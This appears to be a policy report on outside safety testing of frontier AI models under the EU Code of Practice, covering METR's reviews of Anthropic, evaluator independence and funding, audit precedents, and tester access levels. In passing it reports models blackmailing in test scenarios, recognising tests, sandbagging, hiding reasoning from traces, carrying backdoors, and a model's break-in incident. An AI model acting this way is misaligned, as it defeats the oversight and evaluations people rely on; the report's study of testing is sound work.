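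The calculation above doesn't account for how Anthropic found a fourth incident. The company had found the first three with an automated search of about 141,000 transcripts. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that this search missed a set of transcripts. Staff noticed them in August while preparing material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and companies' claims about their safety. Those transcripts contained another break-in, from January 2026, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

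Anthropic's own staff, not METR, found this incident, because the staff had to prepare their evidence for someone else. If the prospect of an outside review raised the share of flaws that staff catch from 0.6 to 0.7, they would miss 30 flaws in 100 instead of 40, before the outsiders had done anything. Staff could also catch fewer flaws if they relaxed because someone else was going to check, but in this case they did not relax.

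### METR's reviews of a safety argument

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's arguments that its models are safe. This differs from red teaming because the reviewers examine whether the evidence supports the company's conclusion, and they may not test a model at all.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues, among other things, that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that unnoticed severe misalignment is very unlikely. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). They worked only from the company's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight.

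The outside reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk of catastrophe. But they attributed this mainly to the models' still-limited abilities, not to the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

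The disagreement about reasons matters because if a model is safe only because it is not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, that safety may disappear with the next model, while good safeguards might last longer. Anthropic had seen some of the weaknesses itself. In its report, it acknowledges that models might have stronger hidden abilities, and might recognise tests more often, than it believes. The reviewers contributed partly by judging how much these gaps mattered, which is hard for people defending their own conclusion.

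METR's other reviews of Anthropic have reached different conclusions. *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (METR, 2025) accepted the company's conclusion that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage. A few months later, METR (2026) did not think Anthropic's February 2026 report adequately supported its argument that there was very little risk of catastrophe from the company's models automating research. For a separate report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) reviewed a version from 11 February and then received a revised one on 3 March, which it expected Anthropic to reflect in the public text. Anthropic's changes to its documentation during that review were useful, but they were not changes to the model.

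The largest of these projects ended in November 2026. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They estimated that its models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

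The outsiders mostly confirmed what insiders believed about the speed of progress. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote that many of METR's conclusions "match my own", in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The commentator thezvi noted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that six weeks earlier the company had put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. That is compatible with METR's estimate of about 2 times, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3. On the early-warning threshold, however, the outsiders looked at the company's evidence and took a less reassuring view. Other experts cannot easily check who is right, since Anthropic redacted much of that evidence.

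### How often outsiders test, and for what

Outside testing was common at the largest Western companies well before the EU could enforce its rules, but it was far from universal. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared eight developers' practices with the Code. It found outside safety testing at five of them: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and the Chinese company Z.ai. It found no mention of outside testing at Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Z.ai named their testers. Some of the information came from the companies' own survey answers.

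Counting outside testers can be misleading, because several may work on the same risk. OpenAI had nine for GPT-5, including METR, the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI. Five worked on biological risks and three on hacking. METR and Apollo Research, which specialises in testing for deception, looked at behaviour related to loss of control. None of the nine had large-scale manipulation as a stated subject, although Microsoft's red team looked at "psychosocial harms". The two testers listed for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the UK institute and Apollo Research, both concentrated on misalignment. A fifth team testing a model for biological risks may well find something, but the calculation suggests that a first outside team testing for manipulation would probably find more. The Code pushes companies to fill such gaps by requiring outside evaluators for every systemic risk.

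Outside testing has since spread to Meta, which had none in the late 2025 comparison. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment in which Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI took part early in 2026, covering the risk from AI agents that the companies use internally. In a progress report that June, METR (2026) said that such periodic reviews of a whole company seemed much more promising for assessing misalignment than reviews of one model on the day of its public release. That poses a difficulty for a mandate that begins when a single model is placed on the market, because a company may use a model heavily internally before any customer sees it.

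### What a fair comparison would need

None of these cases compared an internal and an external team with the same model, skills, access and time, so it is difficult to infer how good either team is. Outsiders usually start after the staff have fixed the flaws they found themselves, so a short list of outside findings may mean that the staff did good work. A long list might include many flaws that the staff would have caught a week later. Companies also have a say in what becomes public, and they may prefer to announce problems they have already solved.

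Researchers could get better evidence by planting known flaws in a model and giving two matched teams a fixed number of hours to find them. Even without such an experiment, a regulator could estimate how many flaws both teams missed by asking company staff and outside testers to list their findings before seeing each other's. Suppose the staff list 12 flaws and the outsiders list 10, with 6 on both lists. The outsiders have found half of the flaws that the staff found. If the two teams' misses are unrelated, the outsiders have probably found about half of all the flaws, so there are about 20 in total. The teams have found 16 between them, which leaves about 4 that neither found.

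Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches. The method underestimates the number of flaws when the teams tend to miss the same ones. If there are 20 flaws and the teams' misses have a correlation of 0.5, they will share about 8 findings, instead of the 6 expected if their misses were independent. The method then estimates 15 flaws in total. The teams have found 14, so only one seems to remain, when there are actually 6. A large overlap could therefore mean either that the teams have found nearly everything or that they are missing the same flaws.

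Some of the evidence needed to compare what outside and company testers find may already exist. The Future of Life Institute says that outside organisations sent Anthropic summaries of their first findings, and that Anthropic tried to reproduce those findings and compared them with its own investigations.

### Limits that both kinds of tester share

Bringing in more outside testers would not solve every problem, because nobody yet knows how to test for certain things reliably. Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024), in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, reviewed the field when the EU was first working out how to apply the AI Act. They found that changing the wording or format of a test could change its result substantially, and that repeating the same test could give noticeably different results. Results also often failed to carry over to real use. For example, Meta had tested whether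 Llama 3 would comply with harmful requests, but had not accounted for users cheaply removing its safeguards.

Testers have learned a lot since 2024, but Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are still no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. A model may do well on behavioural tests only because it learned to do so in training. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, worried that people were talking about "verifying" and "auditing" safety before companies had made claims precise enough to verify.

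Shared limits like these raise the correlation in the calculation. If a model recognises every test and behaves well in all of them, staff and outsiders will miss the same flaw, and so will a third team using the same methods. Better methods and evidence from real use would help, and outsiders may contribute to both. The UK AI Security Institute argued that the science improves faster when more groups work on the problem in different ways. That seems right, although the institute had an interest in the conclusion.

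The institute thought the science too immature for outside evaluations to certify a model as safe. It also acknowledged that it was far from drawing out everything a determined user could get from a model. But evaluation results are still among the best evidence about these models' safety, as Conrad Stosz of the research nonprofit Transluce told NPR.

Bowman and colleagues considered some of their own results better evidence that a behaviour exists than a measure of how common it is. In one set of fictional scenarios, o3 resorted to blackmail in 9% of runs and o4-mini in 1%. A tester who ran such a scenario once, whether inside or outside the company, would have a 91% chance of seeing no blackmail from o3, and a 39% chance after ten runs. With o4-mini, the tester would still have more than a one-in-three chance of missing the behaviour after a hundred runs. The UK institute noted that its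 expert red-teamers usually tried each scenario only once, because the work takes so much human effort.

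## Who counts as independent, and who chooses and pays

An outside tester who finds a dangerous flaw often has to report it to the company that is paying for the test and will choose the testers for its next model. How much weight the report deserves depends partly on what the tester stood to lose. To address this, the Code accepts only evaluators who are independent of the company, but it lets the company choose them.

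### What the Code means by independent

The glossary of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* rules out evaluators' financial, operational or management dependence on the signatory, its subsidiaries or its associates. It gives contractual safeguards and suitable conflict-of-interest policies as ways to keep them free from the signatory's control.

An evaluator whom the provider hires and pays can probably meet this definition. The Code rules out financial dependence, but a fee doesn't always create it. A university laboratory that gets 2% of its budget from a provider can lose the contract and keep operating, while a start-up that gets 70% of its income from the same provider might have to close. Other parts of the Code also seem to allow for paid evaluators, since signatories appoint them and must make sure that they have adequate computing budgets and staff. But the Code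 sets no threshold, so it is unclear whether an evaluator that gets 20% of its income from one provider would qualify.

Operational dependence is harder to define. Every evaluator needs access to the provider's model, so if that counted as dependence, no evaluator would be independent. A more sensible test is whether the evaluator relies on the provider for more than the evaluation requires, for instance because its other research runs on free credits that the provider could withdraw. METR takes no money from AI companies, but NPR quotes METR's disclosure that free computing and work with unreleased models give it an incentive to maintain "a cordial relationship with AI companies".

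The word "associates" could also cause disputes, because the glossary doesn't define it. Large cloud companies have invested in AI developers, and an evaluator might depend on one of those investors without receiving anything from the developer itself.

A firm can be financially independent and still have a conflict of interest. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that staff of the consulting firm Accenture would evaluate it from inside the company. Accenture also has a deal with another part of Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to businesses, and according to NPR the two companies' press releases did not address the possible conflict. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's business, so it may well pass the test of financial dependence, but it would still have a reason to go easy on a product it helps to sell.

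The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, proposes a stricter rule for evaluators who work inside AI companies. They should have no other significant business with the company, and the company should neither own nor govern them. The forum is an industry group, and some signatories run evaluation organisations that would gain if the rule excluded big consultancies. The rule is still sensible, and it would be easier to apply than a test of dependence.

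Personal ties are harder to avoid. METR disclosed that it works in a research centre that also hosts AI company staff, and that some people on the project had close personal relationships with AI company employees. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the British consultancy Adelard and has worked on nuclear safety, told NPR that people with enough expertise have probably crossed paths during their careers. The Code has no specific rule for an engineer who leaves a provider in June, keeps their shares and tests its new model in September. A "suitable" conflict-of-interest policy ought to cover that case, but each evaluator writes its own policy.

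The Code's definition requires that evaluators be free from control over their conclusions and recommendations, but it doesn't mention publication. An evaluator could therefore be free to conclude that a model is dangerous but unable to tell the public. Anthropic, for example, sorts its outside evaluators into three tiers, and those in the lowest tier need its permission to publish their results, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

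### Qualifications, and the AI Office's plan to score evaluators

Appendix 3.4 of the Code lists qualifications for anyone who evaluates a model, inside or outside the company. A team should combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk, and its members can show their expertise in any of these ways:

- a PhD, recognised peer-reviewed publications, or equivalent research or engineering experience relevant to the risk;
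- having designed or developed a published evaluation method for the risk that other experts have reviewed or that many people use;
- three years of work in a directly relevant field or, if the field is very new, equivalent experience from study or from work in a related one.

For outsiders, Appendix 3.5 adds the conditions on significant expertise, information security and confidentiality. The team also needs technical skill, because a virologist with a PhD may have no idea how to draw out a model's knowledge. None of this is very demanding, since the list of qualifications is only indicative and doesn't include ever having found a serious flaw.

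The AI Office wants to define more precisely which external evaluators count as qualified and independent. In June, the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to an online workshop on what to require of evaluators whom providers engage. The Commission selected 20 organisations, partly for their experience in evaluating models, and 19 took part on 15 July. The AI Office proposed scoring evaluators on qualification and independence. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, participants were positive but had some concerns. They asked for clarification of the scoring system and suggested ways to score financial and management independence. The AI Office replied on 21 October in a report that it described as its current view and open to change. Experts whom the Commission appoints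 for its own evaluations come under separate rules.

A published score would let a provider check whether a candidate evaluator was acceptable before signing a contract, and would give officials a common basis for comparing the evaluators named in different Model Reports. It would also give evaluators a better reason to turn down money that might compromise them.

But strict scoring could backfire, because a signatory that can't find a qualified evaluator is allowed to release its model without one. Suppose ten organisations can test for biological risks and a strict independence requirement disqualifies eight. If the other two are busy, the signatory can claim the exception and no outsider tests the model. An evaluator with a modest conflict of interest would probably have been better than none. The AI Office could avoid this by letting signatories appoint lower-scoring evaluators but requiring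 them to give those evaluators' reassuring findings less weight.

It also matters who scores the evaluators. METR gets a small part of its income from a contract to advise the AI Office on how to assess loss of control, so the AI Office would be scoring its own contractor if it scored METR. Some of the organisations that commented on the proposal in July will presumably want good scores under it too. In its *Call for participants* for another workshop, in January 2027, on evaluators with employee-like access, the European Commission asks who could grade evaluators and how to count work they did under confidentiality agreements. The workshop may also discuss rotating individual evaluators and requiring a cooling-off period before people move between an evaluator and the company it tests.

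### What honesty can cost

Suppose an evaluator finds a serious flaw a week before a model's launch. It expects to earn another €2 million from the same provider over the next few years. If it reports the flaw, there is a 40% chance that the provider will take this work elsewhere. If it hides the flaw, there is a 5% chance that someone will find out, which would cost it €5 million in damages and legal fees. The figures are invented, but they show the problem:

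Expected cost of reporting: 0.40 × €2 million = €0.8 million

Expected cost of hiding: 0.05 × €5 million = €0.25 million

Honesty costs €0.55 million more. The two costs would be equal if the chance of exposure rose to 16%, the loss on exposure rose to €16 million, or the chance of losing the client fell to 12.5%.

Most evaluators would surely report a serious flaw despite financial pressure, since they usually went into this work to prevent harm. The pressure probably matters more in smaller decisions that nobody would call dishonest, such as whether to spend another day on a strange result or describe a finding as "serious" or merely "notable".

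Different rules change the two costs as follows:

| Arrangement | Expected cost of reporting | Expected cost of hiding |
|---|---|---|
| Provider chooses and pays | €0.80 million | €0.25 million |
| Pooled fees, provider still chooses | €0.40 million | €0.25 million |
| A third party assigns the evaluator | €0.10 million | €0.25 million |
| Spot checks | €0.80 million | €1.00 million |
| Higher penalties | €0.80 million | €1.00 million |
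| Assignment and spot checks | €0.10 million | €1.00 million |

With pooled fees, all providers pay into a fund that pays evaluators a standard rate. The table halves the assumed value of future work to €1 million, because the provider can no longer offer generous terms. An honest evaluator still stands to lose more than a dishonest one, since the provider can take its next model to someone else. Pooling fees therefore does little to make evaluators independent unless someone other than the provider also chooses them.

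If a regulator or another third party assigns evaluators, their chance of losing work after an unwelcome report might fall to 5%. Some risk would remain because the provider could complain to whoever makes the assignments. In this example, assignment reduces what evaluators can expect to lose by reporting honestly, even if the provider still pays them.

In a spot check, a second team repeats part of the evaluation or reviews the records. The table assumes that this raises the chance of exposure from 5% to 20%. If the records contain a successful attack that the report leaves out, the second team has a good chance of spotting it. Laziness is harder to prove, because the records of a team that stopped looking early contain no unreported attack.

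Under the higher penalty in the table, an evaluator exposed for concealment would lose €20 million instead of €5 million. A small nonprofit may not have €20 million, though, and it can't lose more than it has. Evaluators might also refuse the work, or report every oddity as a danger to protect themselves, if they feared that a court might mistake an honest oversight for concealment. Barring dishonest evaluators from future work may deter them better than a fine.

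Letting the provider choose the evaluator can weaken testing even if nobody lies. Suppose three honest evaluators have a 70%, a 50% and a 20% chance of finding a given flaw. If a third party picks one at random, the average chance is about 47%. If the provider picks the weakest, the chance is 20%, and if that team misses the flaw, it will honestly report that it found nothing. Penalties for dishonesty would not prevent this. Signatories must explain their choice of evaluator in the Model Report, which helps a little. A good system for scoring evaluators would help more, because officials could see that the provider had passed over two better teams.

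Having a third party assign evaluators also has drawbacks. The provider has to share secrets with people it did not choose, some of whom may have close ties to a rival. Few organisations can test for all four main risks, so the third party would need to match evaluators to subjects, and a narrow field might have only one suitable team. As a compromise, the regulator could name three acceptable evaluators and let the provider pick one.

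### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence that such rules change what auditors report comes from audits of industrial pollution. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year field experiment in Gujarat, India, where certain factories had to have their emissions audited every year by an auditor they chose and paid themselves.

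The researchers worked with the state's environmental regulator and randomly divided 473 factories into two groups. In the control group, factories kept hiring their own auditors. In the treatment group, auditors were randomly assigned and received a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent teams repeated the auditors' measurements at some of the factories soon afterwards. In the second year, auditors in the treatment group also earned more if their readings were accurate.

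In the control group, which stayed under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met a standard, and the factories cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average.

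Some auditors worked in both groups at the same time, and they reported more truthfully under the new rules than under the old ones. This makes it hard to blame the false reports on a few dishonest firms.

The Gujarat result is relevant to AI evaluators because those chosen and paid by providers face a similar conflict of interest. But it would be wrong to expect nearly as much false reporting. The Gujarat auditors sold a routine certificate in a market where falsification was normal. There is no comparable evidence about AI evaluators, and several of them have published criticism of companies they work with.

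An inspector's measurement of a chimney is also easier to check than a red team's findings about a model. A second inspector who measures the same chimney soon afterwards should get a similar number. If a second red team breaks a model that the first could not, the first may have been dishonest, less skilled or unlucky. The closest equivalent to a repeat measurement would be to plant a flaw and see whether the evaluators report it.

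The experiment also introduced assignment, central payment and checks together, so it shows that the package worked but not which part contributed most. A regulator that adopted only the pooled fund could not count on the same improvement.

### Two European precedents

The EU already requires some companies to pay for outside checks. Under Article 37 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the largest platforms and search engines must have an independent audit at least once a year at their own expense. These are services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each company chooses its auditor, within limits that are more exact than the Code's:

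- The auditor must not have provided the company with other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to do so for 12 months afterwards.
- The same auditor may not do these audits for the company for more than ten years in a row.
- The fee may not depend on the result.

The companies published their first reports in late 2024. Large accounting firms did much of the work, and the auditors found that several platforms had failed to meet some of their obligations. So auditors don't always give a clean result to the company that pays them. Critics pointed out that the law leaves many duties vague, and that auditors often relied on standards the platforms had set themselves. In some reports, the auditors also declined to give an opinion on matters the Commission was already investigating, which were probably the ones the public cared about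 most.

AI evaluators could face the same difficulty. If a provider defines what counts as an unacceptable cyber risk and an outside evaluator only tests the model against it, strict independence rules won't improve the definition. The Code could still easily borrow the 12-month rule and the ban on fees that depend on results. The 12-month rule might not cover a firm that helps to sell a provider's models, because the firm could argue that its sales work is unrelated to the evaluation. The AI Evaluator Forum's condition would cover that case more clearly.

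The second precedent is a failure of certification. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, filled breast implants with unapproved industrial silicone. Under the EU rules of the time, a manufacturer of such devices chose and paid a private certifier (a "notified body"), and PIP used the German company TÜV Rheinland. TÜV Rheinland visited PIP's premises eight times between November 1998 and January 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never examined the business records or had the implants tested. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after hundreds of thousands of women had received the implants.

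In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine a manufacturer's records, but had to act if there was evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. Courts reached different conclusions about whether TÜV Rheinland was liable to the patients. EU rules now require an unannounced inspection at least once every five years, with tests on a sample of the devices, but manufacturers still choose and pay the notified bodies that certify their devices.

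The PIP case is weak evidence that paid certifiers cannot be trusted, though people often cite it as proof. PIP deliberately deceived its certifier, and an equally passive public inspector who announced every visit might have missed the fraud too. The case is stronger evidence for testing the actual product without warning. Red teamers do test the product, but a provider could give them a more cautious version of the model than the one it releases. Evaluators could come closest to an unannounced inspection by testing the released model through an ordinary customer account that the provider does not recognise as theirs.

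### Where evaluators' money comes from

Evaluators can get money from the providers they test, from donors, from governments or from a fund that all providers pay into. In CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Brown University computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian said money was the basic problem because the field still lacks a viable business model.

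Apollo Research generally asks its clients to pay. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluation should develop into an industry like larger, better-established ones, with fair pay for the work, at least until other funding mechanisms become promising. Apollo Research charges a market rate, refuses any payment that depends on the outcome, and takes no separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. It also keeps staff with a financial interest in a company away from that company's evaluation.

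These rules prevent a provider from openly buying a good result. But the tester in the example could still lose the €2 million of future work, because a provider that dislikes a report can choose not to hire the tester again. The great advantage of having providers pay is that funding grows with the number of models and the companies creating the risks bear the cost. Outside testing would be hard to extend to dozens of models without some form of payment by the industry.

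METR relies mainly on donations. Its supporters include foundations, individual donors and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. It does not accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so an evaluator can now raise a large sum without charging the companies it evaluates. METR needs large sums because it competes with those companies for staff. Its founder, posting on the Effective Altruism Forum as elizabethbarnes, wrote that METR's work depends on people who might otherwise join AI companies, and that it had never accepted payment from the leading companies for running evaluations.

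METR therefore reviewed Anthropic's risk reports without a fee. The reviews mixed agreement with sharp criticism, as one would hope from an independent reviewer, but they can't show that a paid reviewer would have been gentler.

AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of AI companies, was also unpaid for its evaluation of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in the summer of 2026. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI refuses cash from leading AI companies and their executives but accepts free use of models from six companies, including Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. METR makes a similar distinction. Free use is less of a problem than cash because it cannot be spent on salaries, but it is still worth money and a company could withdraw it. Companies could reduce the pressure on evaluators by committing to several years of free use, whatever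 the findings.

Philanthropy also has weaknesses. Donors fund what they care about, and many are particularly interested in extreme risks from the most advanced models. Few would pay to test whether the twentieth-best model on the EU market is good at manipulating voters, especially if the test mainly helped a profitable company comply with the law. An evaluator can also become dependent on one large donor. Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, received about $26 million from Coefficient Giving in 2026, including $22.7 million in October, according to its *Funders* page.

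A donor might also have an interest in the result. Donors who fear AI may be more willing to fund alarming findings, and those who have invested in an AI company may prefer the opposite. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* describes the writer Kevin Bass's claim that some of METR's funding can be traced to a donor's Anthropic shares. Protos had not checked the claim, and the head of Coefficient Giving, which Bass had included in the funding chain, replied that the shares did not go to his organisation. As worded, METR's ban on donations from AI company employees would not exclude an investor who works elsewhere. Publishing the names of large donors and their relevant holdings would make such claims easier to check.

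Public funding avoids any direct commercial interest, and a government can pay for tests that no donor or company wants. But taxpayers then cover part of what it costs a company to sell its product safely. Budgets can also change after an election, and a government trying to attract AI investment may not welcome a harsh report about an investor.

Under a pooled levy, the industry would still pay for evaluations, but no provider would pay its own evaluator directly. MINT Research reports that Miles Brundage, who leads AVERI, has suggested pooled industry funding and a rule under which companies "can pay but not select" their auditors. He was most confident that a deliberate policy would be better than drifting into dependence on the companies' money, and he cited financial auditing as a warning.

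The EU already charges a levy under the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to pay an annual fee of up to 0.05% of their worldwide net income towards the cost of supervising them. In 2025, the EU's General Court annulled the decisions that set the fees for Meta and TikTok, because the Commission had laid down the calculation method in the wrong kind of legal act. A levy for AI evaluations would therefore need a sound legal basis, which the voluntary Code cannot supply. The EU would also have to decide how to divide the cost among providers. A flat fee would burden small providers, whereas with a fee based on revenue, a few large companies would pay for most of the system and expect a say in how it works.

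Evaluators can have some protection without a levy. The AI Evaluator Forum calls for funding that evaluators can count on even after an unflattering report. For example, a provider could sign a three-year contract and pay the first two years in advance. The evaluator would still have to think about renewal, but one unflattering report would not put next month's salaries at risk.

### Can reputation keep paid evaluators honest?

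Supporters of the current arrangement argue that an evaluator's reputation is its main asset. If it hides a flaw and is found out, other clients will stop hiring it, because a clean report is of little use if the public and regulators don't believe it. Evaluators who work with several companies over many years therefore have more to lose than the earlier example suggested.

The argument works if the evaluator's reputation is valuable enough. If exposure would also destroy the evaluator's business with everyone else, and the chance of exposure is 5%, honesty becomes cheaper once that other business is worth more than €11 million, because 5% of €16 million is €0.8 million. An established evaluator with many clients might reach that figure, but a new one with a single large client will not. A client offering €2 million of work would have much less influence over METR, with its $71 million of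 commitments, than over a small start-up.

A big consultancy has a valuable reputation, but it may also have more business to lose with the provider it evaluates. Suppose it earns €20 million from helping customers adopt the provider's models, and a critical report carries a 10% chance of losing that work. The expected cost of reporting honestly then rises by €2 million. Its clients in tax or logistics may hardly notice a scandal about an AI evaluation, so its general reputation may do less to keep it honest than its size suggests.

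Reputation can also fail because providers hire the evaluators, while regulators and the public need the truth. Regulators and the public want an evaluator who finds flaws, but a provider in a hurry may prefer one who is quick, discreet and easy to satisfy, and an evaluator can build a good reputation among providers that way. Arthur Andersen was a famous accounting firm with many clients when it approved the misleading accounts of the energy company Enron. The scandal destroyed the firm in 2002, after Enron's investors had already lost their money.

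Even so, reputation may now constrain AI evaluators more than it does most auditors. They are few, they know each other, and other researchers read their reports closely. NPR reports that several have adopted AEF-1, a voluntary standard that has them answer questions about conflicts of interest and the conditions in which they worked. That makes a weak evaluation harder to hide. If outside testing became compulsory for dozens of models, many more firms would probably enter the market, and most of their reports would get far less attention. Public scores from the AI Office could then give evaluators a reputation to protect with the regulator as well as their clients, provided that missing or hiding a flaw lowered their score.

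## How much access and time outside testers get

An evaluator with no ties to a provider can still run a weak test. Suppose a team gets five days with the public version of a chatbot before its launch. The testers ask for help with a cyberattack in several hundred ways, the chatbot refuses every time, and they truthfully report that they found no dangerous ability. The chatbot may still have the ability, and a more persistent attacker may find wording that gets past the refusals. A false negative like this can be worse than no test if the provider then releases the chatbot with fewer precautions.

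### What each kind of access lets a tester check

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access to a model into three types. With black-box access, testers can only send prompts and read the responses. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's inner workings or some ability to retrain it, and white-box access gives a full view. In practice, access comes in finer steps. To follow them, suppose Heron, the invented flagship model from earlier, can plan a break-in to a hospital's network.

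Testers with only the public interface see what an ordinary customer sees. They can check whether the safeguards work, but they will struggle to measure the model's abilities. If the model refuses to plan a break-in, they can't tell whether it lacks the ability or its safeguards blocked the request. Limits on the number of requests may leave them with too few results for reliable statistics. If they also have to wait for the public release, customers will already be exposed to any danger they find.

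A helpful-only version removes most of the refusals, so Heron now attempts the plan. Providers can also let testers switch off the separate filters that screen prompts and replies. Testers can compare results with the filters on and off to estimate how much of the protection would remain if an attacker bypassed the filters. If Heron tries and fails, the task may be too hard for it, one of its tools may have crashed, or it may be deliberately underperforming.

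Testers can often tell why a model failed a task by reading its reasoning trace, or chain of thought. They might read that Heron found the weak point in the network but gave up when the test software returned an error. They would then repair the software and try again instead of recording a failure. But traces are an incomplete record of what happens inside a model, and a model may learn in training to keep incriminating reasoning out of them.

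Testers can also ask for the probabilities behind a model's words. A language model writes in small units called tokens, and before each one it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated with the earlier tokens in place:

P(answer) = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

Suppose a dangerous answer has four tokens, to which Heron assigns probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1. Heron will then give that answer once in 1,000 tries on average. A tester who can only read replies has a 39% chance of seeing it in 500 tries, and needs about 3,000 tries for a 95% chance. A tester who can have the model score that answer gets its probability in one step. With millions of users, a rate of one in 1,000 could mean thousands of dangerous answers. However, this calculation covers only one exact wording, and real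 answers are longer and can take many forms.

Deeper access lets testers examine and change the model's internals. Activations are the numbers a model computes as it processes a prompt. Testers can train a simple detector, called a probe, to recognise activations that tend to accompany false statements, then look for them when Heron replies that it doesn't know how to enter the network. Gradients show how small changes to the input or the weights would change the output, so software can use them to find attacks much faster than by trial and error. Testers who can retrain the model can check whether a little extra training brings out an ability that prompting did not. According to Charnock and colleagues, white-box methods, which use this kind of access, have uncovered harmful behaviour in open models that testers can miss when they only read replies. Testers can do all of this while the weights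 stay on the provider's servers, by sending instructions to the servers and getting the measurements back.

Testers with full access to one model still learn little about what the company already knows. An engineer might tell them that the company's own team got a much higher hacking score with different tools, or internal records might show that an earlier version of Heron completed the break-in. Testers may also need to see models the company uses only internally. In METR's early 2026 pilot assessment, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, with their raw reasoning traces.

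These kinds of access are poor substitutes for one another. Charnock and colleagues expect black-box testers to have great difficulty finding a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, even with the full training data. A tester who can see every activation may still never learn that the company ignored a warning from its own staff.

### What the Code promises testers

Appendix 3.4 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* covers many of these steps. It gives internal and external evaluators access, "as appropriate", to activations, gradients, raw outputs, chains of thought and the model version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories must consider the security risks when deciding how much access is adequate, and take suitable precautions. Outsiders who could obtain an unreleased model's weights may have to pass a background check.

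Evaluators must also get information that suits the risk and the evaluation method. The Code lists the model's specifications, relevant training data, test sets and past evaluation results. The specifications include the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation begins. The list does not mention staff interviews or incident records.

The computing budget must allow for long, parallel, and repeated runs. Long runs matter more now that models can work on one task for a day or more, because testers who stop a run after an hour cannot know what the model would have achieved with more time. Signatories must also provide engineering support to find the software bugs and stray refusals that make a model look weaker than it is. They must ensure adequate staffing, but for outside evaluators they may rely on the evaluators' own assurance, which evaluators who want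 the contract have an incentive to give.

Evaluators need enough time to design or adapt their tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate period for most risks and methods, though Charnock and colleagues treat it as a requirement. A signatory could justify a shorter period for evaluators who already have a well-tried method, and should allow more for a new one.

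Giving testers four times as many days can give them more than four times as much testing, because set-up and report-writing take the same time either way. Suppose the testers need one day to set up, one day to write their report, and three days for each round of running tests, reading the results and making repairs. Five days allow one round, while 20 days allow six. If a fault in the set-up hides Heron's ability in the first round, the five-day team will report that Heron lacks it. The 20-day team has five more rounds to notice the fault.

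### How much access is "appropriate"

The Code leaves it to signatories to decide when access to activations or gradients is "appropriate". According to Charnock and colleagues, a measure can count as appropriate under the Code if it is best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Best practice means the techniques providers accept as best for assessing and reducing systemic risk, while the state of the art is the forefront of research and technology. The researchers propose three access levels, one for each standard, and each level includes everything in the levels below it.

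| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard in the Code | Best practice | State of the art | More innovative |
| Access to the model | Prompts and replies, reasoning traces, versions saved during training, helpful-only versions, filters on or off | Retraining on the testers' own data, token probabilities, the filters' responses | Activations, gradients, more flexible retraining, full access to the filters |
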